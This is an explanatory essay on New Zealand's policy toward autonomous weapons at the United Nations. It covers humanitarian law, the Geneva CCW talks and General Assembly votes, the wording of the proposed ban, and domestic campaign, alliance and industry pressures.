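# New Zealand's position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

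## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the two UN forums

In November 2021 New Zealand's Cabinet decided to seek a binding international agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Five years later no such agreement exists. States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to start drafting rules, but opposition from the United States and Russia kept them from settling whether the rules will be legally binding, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

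### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Selection is the key difference from an ordinary guided missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has already chosen. With an AWS, a person switches the weapon on or launches it into an area. Software then compares what the sensors detect with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires when the match is close enough. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

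Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees. At the low end are defensive systems that armed forces have used for decades, such as a ship's gun that, in automatic mode, tracks an incoming missile and shoots at it faster than any sailor could. That gun meets the definition, but it works for short periods, close to the ship, against missiles rather than people, and the crew can turn it off. People have less control over each strike as those limits are loosened, for example if the weapon flies for longer, searches a wider area, targets vehicles or people, or has no radio link for calling it back. At the high end are weapons meant to operate entirely outside human control. Some of this is already happening. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, pointed to autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine.

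New Zealand (2024) concluded in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that weapons at different points on this spectrum may need different controls.

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, though the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed them in Geneva since 2017, has tried to find one that everybody could accept. A definition based on current technology could leave out future weapons, so New Zealand wants a flexible one that names no particular technology. Agreement is presumably also difficult because the definition determines which states have to give something up. A wide definition would cover the ship-defence guns that many navies own, but one limited to weapons with no human control might cover nothing that any government admits to building.

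The Geneva talks are formally about *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, abbreviated as LAWS in their documents. New Zealand leaves out the word "lethal". Its reasons are that lethality is not a formal term in the law of war, and that its concern is the use of force, whether or not a system kills. New Zealand's category therefore includes a machine that picks out and destroys unmanned radar stations, or one that only wounds, both of which could arguably fall outside the Geneva category.

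### The rules any weapon has to meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, and states broadly accept that it does. They dispute whether anyone can use such weapons and still comply with the law.

The rule of *distinction* requires forces to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and other protected people, whom they must never attack. A machine-gunner may fire on soldiers crossing a field, but not on one who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. New Zealand observed that a combatant can become protected very quickly, through wounds or surrender, and that recognising this requires interpreting the situation as well as the person's physical form.

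*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm it would probably cause is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. A commander who could kill a lone sniper only by bringing down a block of flats full of families must not give the order. Applying the rule means weighing two different kinds of thing, both partly in the future, and New Zealand doubts that anyone can easily break this judgment down into instructions for a computer.

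*Precaution* requires an attacker to take every feasible step to avoid or reduce civilian losses. If artillery can destroy a bridge equally well at noon, when market traffic is crossing, or at three in the morning, the attacker should wait until the traffic has gone. The rule relies on proportionality, because an attacker with no sound estimate of the likely harm will struggle to work out which precautions would reduce it.

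At a GGE meeting in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States maintained that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines cannot panic, and Cuba replied that a human tendency to panic may be a good thing. Human Rights Watch, which advocates a treaty and had little sympathy for the Russian side, recorded the exchange in *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Still, the two positions are less opposed than they sound. A commander can make many of the legal judgements in advance if the weapon will run for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but those judgements become outdated if it searches for targets for two days across a populated district. Duration, area and type of target therefore matter more than whether machines in general are more careful than soldiers.

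IHL also requires a state to carry out a *weapons review*, its own legal check of a new weapon, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Before an army fields a drone that recognises tanks by their heat, for example, its lawyers and engineers have to find out whether it also mistakes tractors for tanks. States that do not want a new treaty can cite these reviews as an existing safeguard. New Zealand supports stronger reviews but considers them insufficient on their own. States share no common standard for them and have no duty to publish the results. It is also uncertain how reliably tests can predict what a system with some autonomous functions will do in use.

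### The Convention in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), which diplomats call the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. The main treaty sets out how states join, meet and add to it, while the bans and restrictions are in five separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. According to a booklet by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), three protocols date from 1980 and cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States added a fourth in 1995, on lasers designed to blind, and a fifth in 2003, on unexploded and abandoned munitions.

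The protocol on blinding laser weapons is the precedent that matters most for autonomous weapons, because states banned the lasers before anyone had used them, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Given the war in Ukraine, it is doubtful that autonomous weapons can still be banned before they are used.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it. A country joining the CCW must accept at least two protocols and can decline the others, and a new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. Even if the Geneva talks produced a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia or the United States could still decline to join it.

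The CCW has 128 member states, which it calls High Contracting Parties. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine among them, so most of the countries whose weapons are at issue are parties. Iran and North Korea have not joined, and neither have most of New Zealand's neighbours, including Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa and Tonga. Nauru is the only Pacific island state in the United Nations that has joined.

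The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Their Review Conference, normally held every five years, set up the GGE in December 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of the following year's meeting. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations rather than a panel of specialists, and it is open to every party. What it may do depends on its mandate, and delegations argue over the verbs used there. In 2018 and 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles. The Review Conference of December 2021 told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties went further and asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. From 2024 the Dutch chair drafted these elements in a "rolling text", which the chair revised from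 session to session. None of these mandates contained the word "negotiate", which would have committed the parties to bargaining over an agreement.

The GGE decides by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion quoted by Human Rights Watch defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so a single state can block a decision. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia held up a meeting by refusing to adopt the agenda, on the ground that its representatives could not travel to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days to the dispute and spent the other three in informal talks with no procedural weight. In November 2026 nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swiss news report relayed by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and the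 final mandate uses "elaborate" instead, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

The CCW's preamble stresses how desirable it is that all states join, "especially the militarily significant States", and consensus makes those states more likely to stay because they cannot be outvoted. Consensus has also produced a ban on blinding lasers. But the parties have adopted no new protocol since 2003, and any state can block agreement, whether it wants a better outcome or none at all.

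### The Article 8 route

The CCW allows negotiations to open without consensus. Under Article 8, any party may at any time propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary (official record-keeper), notifies all the parties and asks whether they want a conference on the proposal. If a majority agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly convene one. The treaty requires that majority to include at least eighteen parties, but with 128 parties a majority is 65, the figure Stop Killer Robots gives. All states can take part in the conference on equal terms, including those that never joined the CCW, such as Fiji.

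By September 2026, 70 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft elements, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. That is enough on paper for an Article 8 conference, but the declarations are not 70 votes for one. Many of those states signed a joint statement that looked forward to a "consensus outcome", and a government can want negotiations that include the United States and Russia without wanting to force talks through over both countries' objections.

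A majority can call the conference, but Article 8 does not provide that a majority can adopt a new protocol there. New protocols are to be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention", so opponents could again insist on consensus.

### The General Assembly in New York

The other forum is the UN General Assembly. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote and resolutions pass by majority, so no single country can block one. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every member state also has a seat. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

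The Assembly cannot bind states to rules about weapons. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations and are worded accordingly. In a resolution on the CCW, for example, the Assembly "calls upon" states outside the convention to join, but they remain free to ignore it. A vote of 163 to 5 is therefore good evidence of what governments are prepared to support in public, but it does not change any country's legal obligations.

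The Assembly can, however, start negotiations on a treaty that binds the states that join it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons began this way. Groups of willing states negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) at their own conferences outside the UN. Human Rights Watch cites all three treaties as models because the negotiators could decide by vote and worked to deadlines. But a treaty made without the main military powers may not restrain them, and supporters of the CCW route would rather have weaker rules that those powers accept. New Zealand has stayed involved in both forums. It called the GGE useful for sharing expertise, and it valued the Assembly for having a wider membership than the CCW, whose parties are mostly in the global North.

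### Two tiers, and the states for and against

Most proposals for new rules take a two-tier approach (some documents call it "two-track"). The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, and the second regulates the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long they may operate. Because autonomy comes in degrees, a government can support a ban on the most autonomous weapons and still keep its ship-defence guns. Proposals differ on where to draw the line between the tiers. In July 2022 eight states proposed to prohibit weapons that violate IHL or are designed for use outside "meaningful human control", a phrase with no settled meaning. Seven European states would have prohibited only weapons with no human control at all. Stop Killer Robots wants the first tier to include every autonomous weapon that targets people, which the GGE's text does not do.

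By the campaign's count, 130 states now favour a binding instrument of some kind. New Zealand is among the more active of them, along with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the seven countries' joint proposal of October 2026. Opponents include the United States, which prefers voluntary guidelines, and Russia, which opposed new rules of any sort in 2022. Israel and the United Kingdom also opposed a binding protocol in 2021. Other governments will negotiate on the draft elements but have not endorsed a treaty. Opinion at the Geneva meetings is more evenly divided than the count of 130 may suggest. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the GGE's formal sessions in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had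 not declared a position.

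## What New Zealand wants banned and what it wants regulated

Cabinet's External Relations and Security Committee approved New Zealand's policy on 16 November 2021, at a meeting chaired by Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern. The two-page minute of that meeting, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), is still the basis for what the country's diplomats ask for.

Phil Twyford, the Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control, announced the policy on 30 November. In a statement carried in full by the public-sector news site Inside Government, he called the prospect of machines deciding to take a human life "abhorrent and inconsistent with New Zealand's interests and values". He said the evidence suggested that nobody was yet using fully autonomous weapons in battle. By early 2024, autonomous military technology was starting to enter service, according to the *New Zealand Disarmament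 and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT), which runs the country's disarmament diplomacy.

A new government reconfirmed the policy in January 2024. According to *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ, officials told ministers that month that New Zealand needed continued access to military technology for its own security and for *interoperability*, the ability to fight alongside its partners' forces. They said human oversight had to come with that access. Twyford had made much the same promise about interoperability in 2021, under the previous government.

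### What ministers agreed to

New Zealand's main commitment is to advocate a legally binding instrument. Ministers called new rules urgent and wanted them partly so that armed forces could realise the weapons' "potential military benefits", an unusual reason for a disarmament policy. They noted that New Zealand's close military partners were already pursuing such weapons and that some existing systems were acceptable.

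The instrument they had in mind would expressly prohibit systems "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". All other autonomous weapons would be subject to controls or "positive obligations", which are duties to do something, such as training operators or limiting the area a weapon searches. These measures would have to ensure "sufficient human control or oversight" over each weapon from design to use.

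Ministers also agreed to support stronger weapons reviews, and to back interim measures such as non-binding guidelines, declarations or norms as long as these did not prejudice a later treaty. They wanted the December 2021 Review Conference to give the GGE an ambitious new mandate, but left diplomats free to work in "any other credible fora that emerge". MFAT later gave the limits of the CCW as the reason for its work at the General Assembly.

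These proposals concern other countries as much as New Zealand, and none of them changes New Zealand's own law. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected to this on the day of the announcement, in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*. The campaign praised the government for getting its agencies and the technology industry to agree on a principled position. But it pointed out, as it already had in a submission on a petition to Parliament, that a treaty would take years to negotiate and that New Zealand could pass its own law without waiting for one.

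### The wording of the ban

New Zealand has varied its description of the weapons it wants to ban. The 2021 minute refers to "legal *or* ethical requirements". In May 2024 New Zealand told the UN Secretary-General that it wanted to prohibit systems that cannot comply with IHL "*and* fail to meet relevant ethical requirements".

The difference matters for a weapon that complies with the law but is ethically unacceptable. Suppose a drone could pick out enemy soldiers in an empty desert, never mistake a civilian for one, and hold its fire when somebody surrendered. Many people would still object to letting it kill. Responding to New Zealand's announcement, Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that killing people on the basis of sensor data processed by machines would violate human dignity. States would have to prohibit this drone if failing either the legal or the ethical requirement is enough for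 a ban, but they would only have to regulate it if a weapon must fail both.

New Zealand's wording leaves unclear whether it wants to ban weapons that fail either legal or ethical requirements, or only those that fail both. A weapon too unpredictable "to meet legal or ethical requirements" may be one that meets neither. The "and" in the 2024 sentence could mean that a weapon must fail both tests to be banned, or it could join two kinds of weapon that New Zealand wants to ban. In the same submission, New Zealand wrote that weapons meeting "ethical and legal requirements" may have legitimate benefits, which suggests that a weapon has to meet both. Banning only weapons that fail both would also allow a weapon that violates IHL but raises no separate ethical objection, which New Zealand can hardly have intended. Still, anyone drafting a treaty from this wording would have to choose between the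 two readings.

The 2024 wording is probably narrower than the 2021 wording in that respect, but it is wider in another. In 2021 ministers wanted to ban weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet the ethical requirement. The desert drone is very predictable, so it might fall outside that ban even on the wide reading of "or", unless "controllable" means that a person decides on each strike. In the 2024 submission, the ethical requirement stands on its own, and unpredictability is only an example of how a weapon could fail to comply with IHL.

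Ethics had a smaller place in New Zealand's statements in Geneva. At the GGE's first session of 2024, Nicholas Clutterbuck, a New Zealand diplomat there, called for a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, including any whose effects nobody can anticipate or control, and for regulation of the rest, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He added that "relevant ethical concerns should be duly reflected", but did not specify whether in the ban or in the regulations. At the second session, held after the May submission, Jikita de Schot of the ministry repeated the IHL test but left out the sentence on ethics, according to the ministry's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems – General statement*. Under her wording, the desert drone is clearly a matter for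 regulation. The two short speeches do not replace a Cabinet decision, but other delegations at the GGE heard them.

Even the widest version leaves much to negotiate, because New Zealand has never listed the ethical requirements. It told the Secretary-General that views differ on replacing human decisions with algorithms, and that questions remain about moral responsibility and human dignity, including the dignity of combatants.

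### Three weapons

New Zealand has not published a list of weapons it would ban. The three cases here illustrate how its test might work and are not official rulings.

The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said in reply to an official information request that the only autonomous weapon it employs is the Phalanx, a close-range gun that automatically defends some of its navy's ships against missiles. The gun has been in service for decades, and its job is narrow enough for the crew to predict fairly well what it will do, so it would almost certainly pass the test. States would then regulate it, perhaps with rules on when the crew may switch to automatic mode and what they must first check about nearby aircraft. The ban New Zealand proposes would therefore not have removed any weapon its own forces had in June 2025.

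A radar-seeking loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area, detects emissions that match a stored list of enemy radars, and dives on the source. A radar is a more distinctive target than a person, but its signal doesn't show whether it is beside a clinic or on a bare hill. Soldiers can judge the likely civilian harm in advance if they launch the weapon for twenty minutes over a strip of coast they scouted that morning. They probably can't if it will fly for six hours over a whole province, and its effects are then of the kind New Zealand calls unpredictable.

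So the same aircraft could be either banned or regulated, which is a problem for a test that classifies weapons rather than attacks. A treaty could require makers to build in a time limit and a fixed search area, or it could ban certain uses without restricting the aircraft's design.

A drone could select people using software trained on images or movements of fighters. Nobody can fully list the features such software has learned to look for, and it may miss the signs that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. New Zealand also warned that biases in the data behind targeting algorithms could lead to violations of IHL and human rights law. For now, this drone looks like the clearest candidate for a ban under any version of the wording. If engineers ever made it reliable, whether it was banned would depend, as with the desert drone, on whether the wording used "or" or "and".

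New Zealand's defence minister, Judith Collins, said in April 2025 that the country's forces would not have drones that "use AI to go around hunting people", and that a human should always be in charge, according to RNZ's *'There should always be a human in charge'* (2025). This position is stricter than what New Zealand has clearly asked of other countries, but Collins stated it in an interview, and a successor could drop it without changing any law.

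### Is existing law enough?

New Zealand and most of its opponents agree that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. New Zealand's case for a treaty starts from its doubt that all of these weapons can comply with that law.

The United States prefers statements on how existing law applies. In May 2023 it and six other states, including Australia and the United Kingdom, offered the GGE draft articles on prohibited weapons, distinction, proportionality, precaution and accountability (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, *American Journal of International Law*, 2023). The seven states presented these as clarifications of what IHL already requires. The GGE did not adopt them, but their reasoning is hard to dismiss. If a weapon cannot comply with IHL, using it is already unlawful, so it is unclear what a new ban would add.

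This objection applies most strongly to the version of the test de Schot gave in Geneva, because a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL largely repeats IHL. A ban on ethical grounds would create new law. New Zealand's ban leaves ethics out, which makes it easier for sceptical states to accept but also easier for them to call redundant.

New Zealand argues that existing law is unclear where it most needs to be clear. Each government now decides for itself which weapons can comply with the law, and the technology is changing fast, so New Zealand expects some states to misjudge. An agreed prohibition would settle some of those cases in advance. Ministers also want limits on developing these weapons as well as using them, which could stop a weapon before it is used in an attack.

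New Zealand also fears that IHL will weaken if no human is accountable for a mistaken strike. Investigators can ask what a person knew when they picked the wrong target, but a commander may not have foreseen a strike on a target picked by software. A defender of existing law would reply that whoever launched the weapon is responsible. This argument is reasonable for the twenty-minute flight along the coast, but less convincing for a system whose designers could not predict its behaviour.

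New Zealand supports efforts to improve weapons reviews but wants specific rules as well. Some might object that states should fix the reviews before they write a treaty. The Australian Defence Force convened a meeting in Sydney in April 2024 on how to review autonomous weapons, its second in two years, with experts from eight states including New Zealand, according to a report summary reproduced by barnoldlaw (2024), in *Weapons*. Better reviews would help with testing and common standards, but they would not resolve a dispute between two governments that test the same weapon properly and disagree about whether it is lawful. A review that covers only the law also cannot determine whether a lawful weapon is ethically acceptable.

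### Why New Zealand does not want to ban them all

New Zealand told the Secretary-General that it rejects a blanket ban because some autonomous weapons may offer legitimate military benefits and because a proposal to ban all of them would not "gain broad support at this time".

The more serious criticism comes from groups that do not want a blanket ban either. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would regulate many autonomous weapons but prohibit any that target human beings, however well they work. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called such a prohibition "absolutely essential" and found none in the 2021 policy. Twyford's own words seem to support one too. If delegating the decision to take a human life is abhorrent, as he says, the natural rule is that machines may not select people as targets, however good their software.

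New Zealand's published reasons do not really answer this. A ban on targeting people would still allow both the Phalanx and the radar hunter, so to support its argument about military benefits, New Zealand needs to give an example of a weapon that selects people and is worth keeping. It has not done so. Its argument about broad support is stronger, because a prohibition on all weapons that target people would probably lose the support of more states than one on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. But that is a judgement about negotiating tactics, and it does not show what New Zealand would accept if enough other governments supported the wider ban.

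The dangers New Zealand describes also go beyond what its proposed ban would prevent. The government considers it almost certain that autonomous weapons will spread and eventually reach armed groups, which could use them for terrorism or crime. It expects that some police forces may adopt them and that authoritarian governments could use them against minorities. It also worries that leaders will resort to force more readily. Accurate and predictable weapons could cause all of these harms, and the ban would not cover such weapons. Regulations would have to address the risk, but New Zealand has said much less about the regulations than about the ban.

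### How much control is "sufficient"?

The regulations would aim for "sufficient human control or oversight", which is imprecise. Control suggests that a person directs the weapon, while oversight may mean only that somebody watches a screen and can intervene. Almost any armed force could call its arrangements sufficient. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, as RNZ noted, and does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

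New Zealand concedes most of this. It described "sufficient" and "meaningful" control and "appropriate human judgement" as overlapping and sometimes competing ideas, and thought the international community was still some way from a definitive answer. It defends the loose wording by arguing that different weapons need different amounts of control. That is a fair reason to have several standards, but negotiators would still have to write them down, specifying how long a weapon may search, over what area, and who can call it off. The campaigners' preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", has the same problem, though the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) shows that the organisation was still urging states to preserve it in November 2026.

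New Zealand does use the stronger phrase "meaningful human control" for nuclear weapons. In April 2025 it sent the Secretary-General a separate submission on military AI, which called it essential to maintain such control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems until states eliminate them. New Zealand is a party to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so it was not endorsing human-controlled arsenals as a permanent arrangement.

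### Do voluntary measures help or delay a treaty?

New Zealand holds that voluntary measures can spread good practice but cannot replace binding rules. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots feared in 2021 that "aggressive states" seeking military dominance would encourage voluntary measures to delay effective progress.

New Zealand's endorsement of a US-led declaration in early 2024 is a good test of that fear. The United States announced the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. States that endorse it pledge to train their personnel, test their systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration prohibits no weapons. Two American defence officials confirmed in a commentary meant to promote it that it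 also adds no legal obligations (Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). The first version had a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed the nuclear provisions before New Zealand joined, which CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, regretted. New Zealand endorsed the declaration without this safeguard, which it called essential a year later.

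Critics disagreed about how much harm the Declaration would do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) described it as a positive signal that was not enough to address the problem. A Stop Killer Robots official quoted in the *American Journal of International Law* article called it "an attempt to radically undermine" the effort towards a treaty.

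In May 2024 New Zealand told the Secretary-General that it still wanted binding rules and regarded the Declaration as an interim measure. MFAT's public policy page, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the Declaration the same way. In October 2026 New Zealand was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol. The Declaration cannot have created American opposition to a treaty, because the United States was already recommending a non-binding code of conduct instead in 2021.

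But the campaigners were worried about what other states would do with voluntary measures, and the evidence on that is less comforting. The United States still opposes binding rules, and it can now offer undecided governments the Declaration as an alternative. Each endorsement presumably makes the Declaration look more respectable, including the one from New Zealand, which is known for wanting a treaty. The endorsing states did agree that the Declaration was "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere, so New Zealand can keep asking for a treaty and the United States can keep refusing one.

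## Campaigners, researchers and defence interests in New Zealand

In the eight years before Cabinet's decision of November 2021, New Zealand ministers said they would develop a policy on autonomous weapons but did not develop one. Murray McCully, then Foreign Minister, promised campaigners a policy in July 2013. Two years later, Stop Killer Robots noted that the government was still in "listening mode", and McCully pointed out that nobody had yet developed the technology.

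In an August 2020 press release published by Scoop, *Killer robots growing support for ban but New Zealand's stance remains weak*, campaigners complained that New Zealand diplomats had attended the eight Geneva meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2019 but had not supported the states asking for new law. The Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control had told the campaigners in April 2019 that "international law already sets limits" on such weapons and that New Zealand would concentrate on using existing law. The minister's position was close to the American argument that New Zealand now rejects.

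A select committee of MPs discussed autonomous weapons on 2 May 2019. RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019) reports that Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch asked New Zealand to lead negotiations on a treaty. MFAT officials replied that existing law already banned the weapons implicitly, that they wanted to make the ban explicit, and that states could not agree on definitions. Winston Peters, the disarmament minister, declined to give an off-the-cuff answer on whether he should lead a campaign. David Seymour, leader of the ACT party, joked that Vladimir Putin's killer robots would be "quaking in their boots" if New Zealand sent its prime minister to see him. Both men's parties later joined the coalition government that reconfirmed the policy in 2024.

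By August 2020 Human Rights Watch had counted 30 states that wanted a ban. They included Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and China (which opposed only the use of the weapons), but not Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States. New Zealand would have had to break with its main defence partners to support a ban.

### The campaign and its petition

Most of the domestic pressure came from the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 11 organisations coordinated by Peace Movement Aotearoa. Its members are mainly church, peace and human rights groups, though the 2020 list also included the Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand, an industry association. Its best-known ally was Wareham, who coordinated the global campaign at the time.

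Human Rights Watch attributed the 2021 decision to eight years of pressure from this coalition, though it was part of the same campaign and had an interest in saying so. It also credited Twyford, by then the disarmament minister. He probably made the difference, because campaigners had been asking for much the same thing since 2013 with little result. Twyford consulted other governments, spoke at universities and addressed a symposium of experts in April 2021. In August he hosted a "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at Parliament, where the speakers included Wareham and the New Zealand Red Cross.

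The campaign launched a petition on 10 December 2020 and handed it over online at the end of September 2021. The campaign asked Parliament to pass a law against developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapons in New Zealand, and to urge the government to support negotiations on a treaty prohibiting them. At the handover, Murray Overton said that the international community had "repeatedly proved itself unable to respond to increasingly complex conflicts" (Christian World Service, 2021). If he was right, New Zealand had a good reason to pass its own law without waiting for a treaty.

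Cabinet agreed to seek a treaty less than seven weeks later. The request for a domestic law was less successful. A select committee heard the campaigners in April 2022, and the petition moved to the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee in June. That committee reported in November. In another press release, Scoop's *Killer Robots*, the campaign wrote that the report recommended national legislation and guidelines to accompany the international work but did not fully support the request for action at home. All the submissions supporting the petition had stressed the need for domestic action, including one from the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, which advises the government. The campaign also complained that part of the report seemed to confuse search-and-rescue machines with weapons.

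New Zealand still appears to have no law that specifically bans autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade says the country controls trade in weapons and in materials that can be used to make them. Export controls do not, however, stop the Defence Force from buying a weapon or a local company from developing one for it. A domestic ban could prevent both, and no other country could block it. But it would restrain only New Zealand, and its definitions might differ from those in a later treaty.

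The coalition's members have kept up both demands. In April 2025, Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand said in their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* that a new international instrument was urgently needed. Christian World Service's *Stop Killer Robots* asks for a prohibition within New Zealand as well.

### What the 2021 survey can show

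MFAT commissioned a public survey in 2021 to inform the policy. The polling company Colmar Brunton questioned 2,000 people, and 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. Opposition was higher among women (81%) than men (62%). Opponents outnumbered supporters in every age, ethnic, regional, income and education group.

A random sample of that size gives the 72% a margin of error of only about two percentage points, and chance could not plausibly explain the 19-point gap between women and men. Most New Zealanders evidently disliked the idea. It is harder to know what they were picturing, which depends heavily on how a pollster describes the weapons.

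An international poll from the same period illustrates the problem. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reported that 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. The question, published by Human Rights Watch (2021), described systems that would attack targets "without human intervention" and contrasted them with drones "where humans select and attack targets". Few people reading that description would think of a ship's gun shooting down missiles. Differences in wording or sampling could explain the gap between this 61% and New Zealand's 72%, so the two polls don't show that New Zealanders are unusually opposed to these weapons.

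People who oppose the use of a weapon can also disagree about what the government should do about it. Twyford told the August dialogue that a recent survey, presumably this one, had also found strong support for government action to "ban or limit" autonomous weapons. Both what the petition asks for and Cabinet's more permissive policy would fit that description. Someone who opposes the weapons in a survey might still hesitate to support a ban if it meant that the navy could no longer train with Australia's.

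### Do alliances and industry hold New Zealand back?

Jeremy Moses, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath, researchers at the University of Canterbury, thought that public opinion would not be enough. In an article that RNZ (2021) published in the month of the dialogue, they argued that two interests restrained the government.

The first was military. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in robotics, AI and autonomy, and wanted systems that would let their forces coordinate more closely in battle. If New Zealand led a movement to ban or regulate those systems, its forces might be shut out of exercises that used them. The authors doubted that the foreign and defence ministries would risk this while partners were pressing New Zealand to take a harder line on China.

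They were also concerned that it would be difficult to regulate the weapons without inhibiting profitable research. Computer vision, robotics and the software that coordinates swarms of machines have civilian uses, but New Zealand companies and universities could also end up supplying them to weapons programmes abroad. New Zealanders had already argued about this when Rocket Lab, a US-owned company, launched American military payloads from New Zealand.

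Moses, Ford and Troath therefore thought it premature to hope for another "anti-nuclear moment" like that of the 1980s, when New Zealand banned nuclear weapons from its territory and lost its alliance with the United States as a result. They recommended finding out what local researchers were working on and what Australia and the United States were likely to deploy, and talking to industry and defence partners. They added that a domestic law might show that the government was not seriously committed, but would meet the same resistance.

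Three months later Cabinet adopted the policy. The researchers had been too pessimistic in seeing little sign that public opinion would move a cautious government, whatever part opinion played in the decision. They were more accurate about what the policy would have to accommodate. Besides promising interoperability with defence partners, Twyford assured the public that the technology sector could still pursue "the peaceful development of AI", according to Newshub's *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'* (2021). Cabinet also avoided both a blanket ban and a domestic law.

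This is consistent with their argument but does not prove it, because ministers who simply believed that some autonomous weapons were useful would have written much the same policy. The claim about industry also looks weaker than the one about alliances, at least for 2021, since an AI industry association belonged to the campaign and campaigners credited the government with bringing the technology sector on board.

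Later events support the view that both interests matter. RNZ (2024) reported that the Defence Force's science unit held more than 30 in-person meetings on advanced technology with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in 2024. New Zealand was then "exploring" whether to join the technology part of AUKUS, those three countries' security pact. A Defence Force release, NZDF (2025), listed further engagements with the same countries on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Judith Collins, then defence minister, told an industry event that New Zealand could "genuinely compete" in fields such as space, sensors and autonomous systems, according to speech notes quoted by RNZ (2025). So by then the government was encouraging local companies to enter the industry that the researchers had expected it to be reluctant to regulate.

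But the partners have not shut New Zealand out. In July 2026 it joined a US project to speed up the use of AI in warfare (Otago Daily Times, *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting*, 2026), and three months later it co-sponsored a proposal for treaty negotiations that the United States opposed. Perhaps New Zealand can do both because the treaty is still a long way off. It risks little by asking for rules while its partners can prevent their adoption or decline to join. The researchers' argument will get a harder test if a treaty ever prohibits a system that Australia or the United States wants to use alongside New Zealand's forces.

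### The working group and the Defence Force

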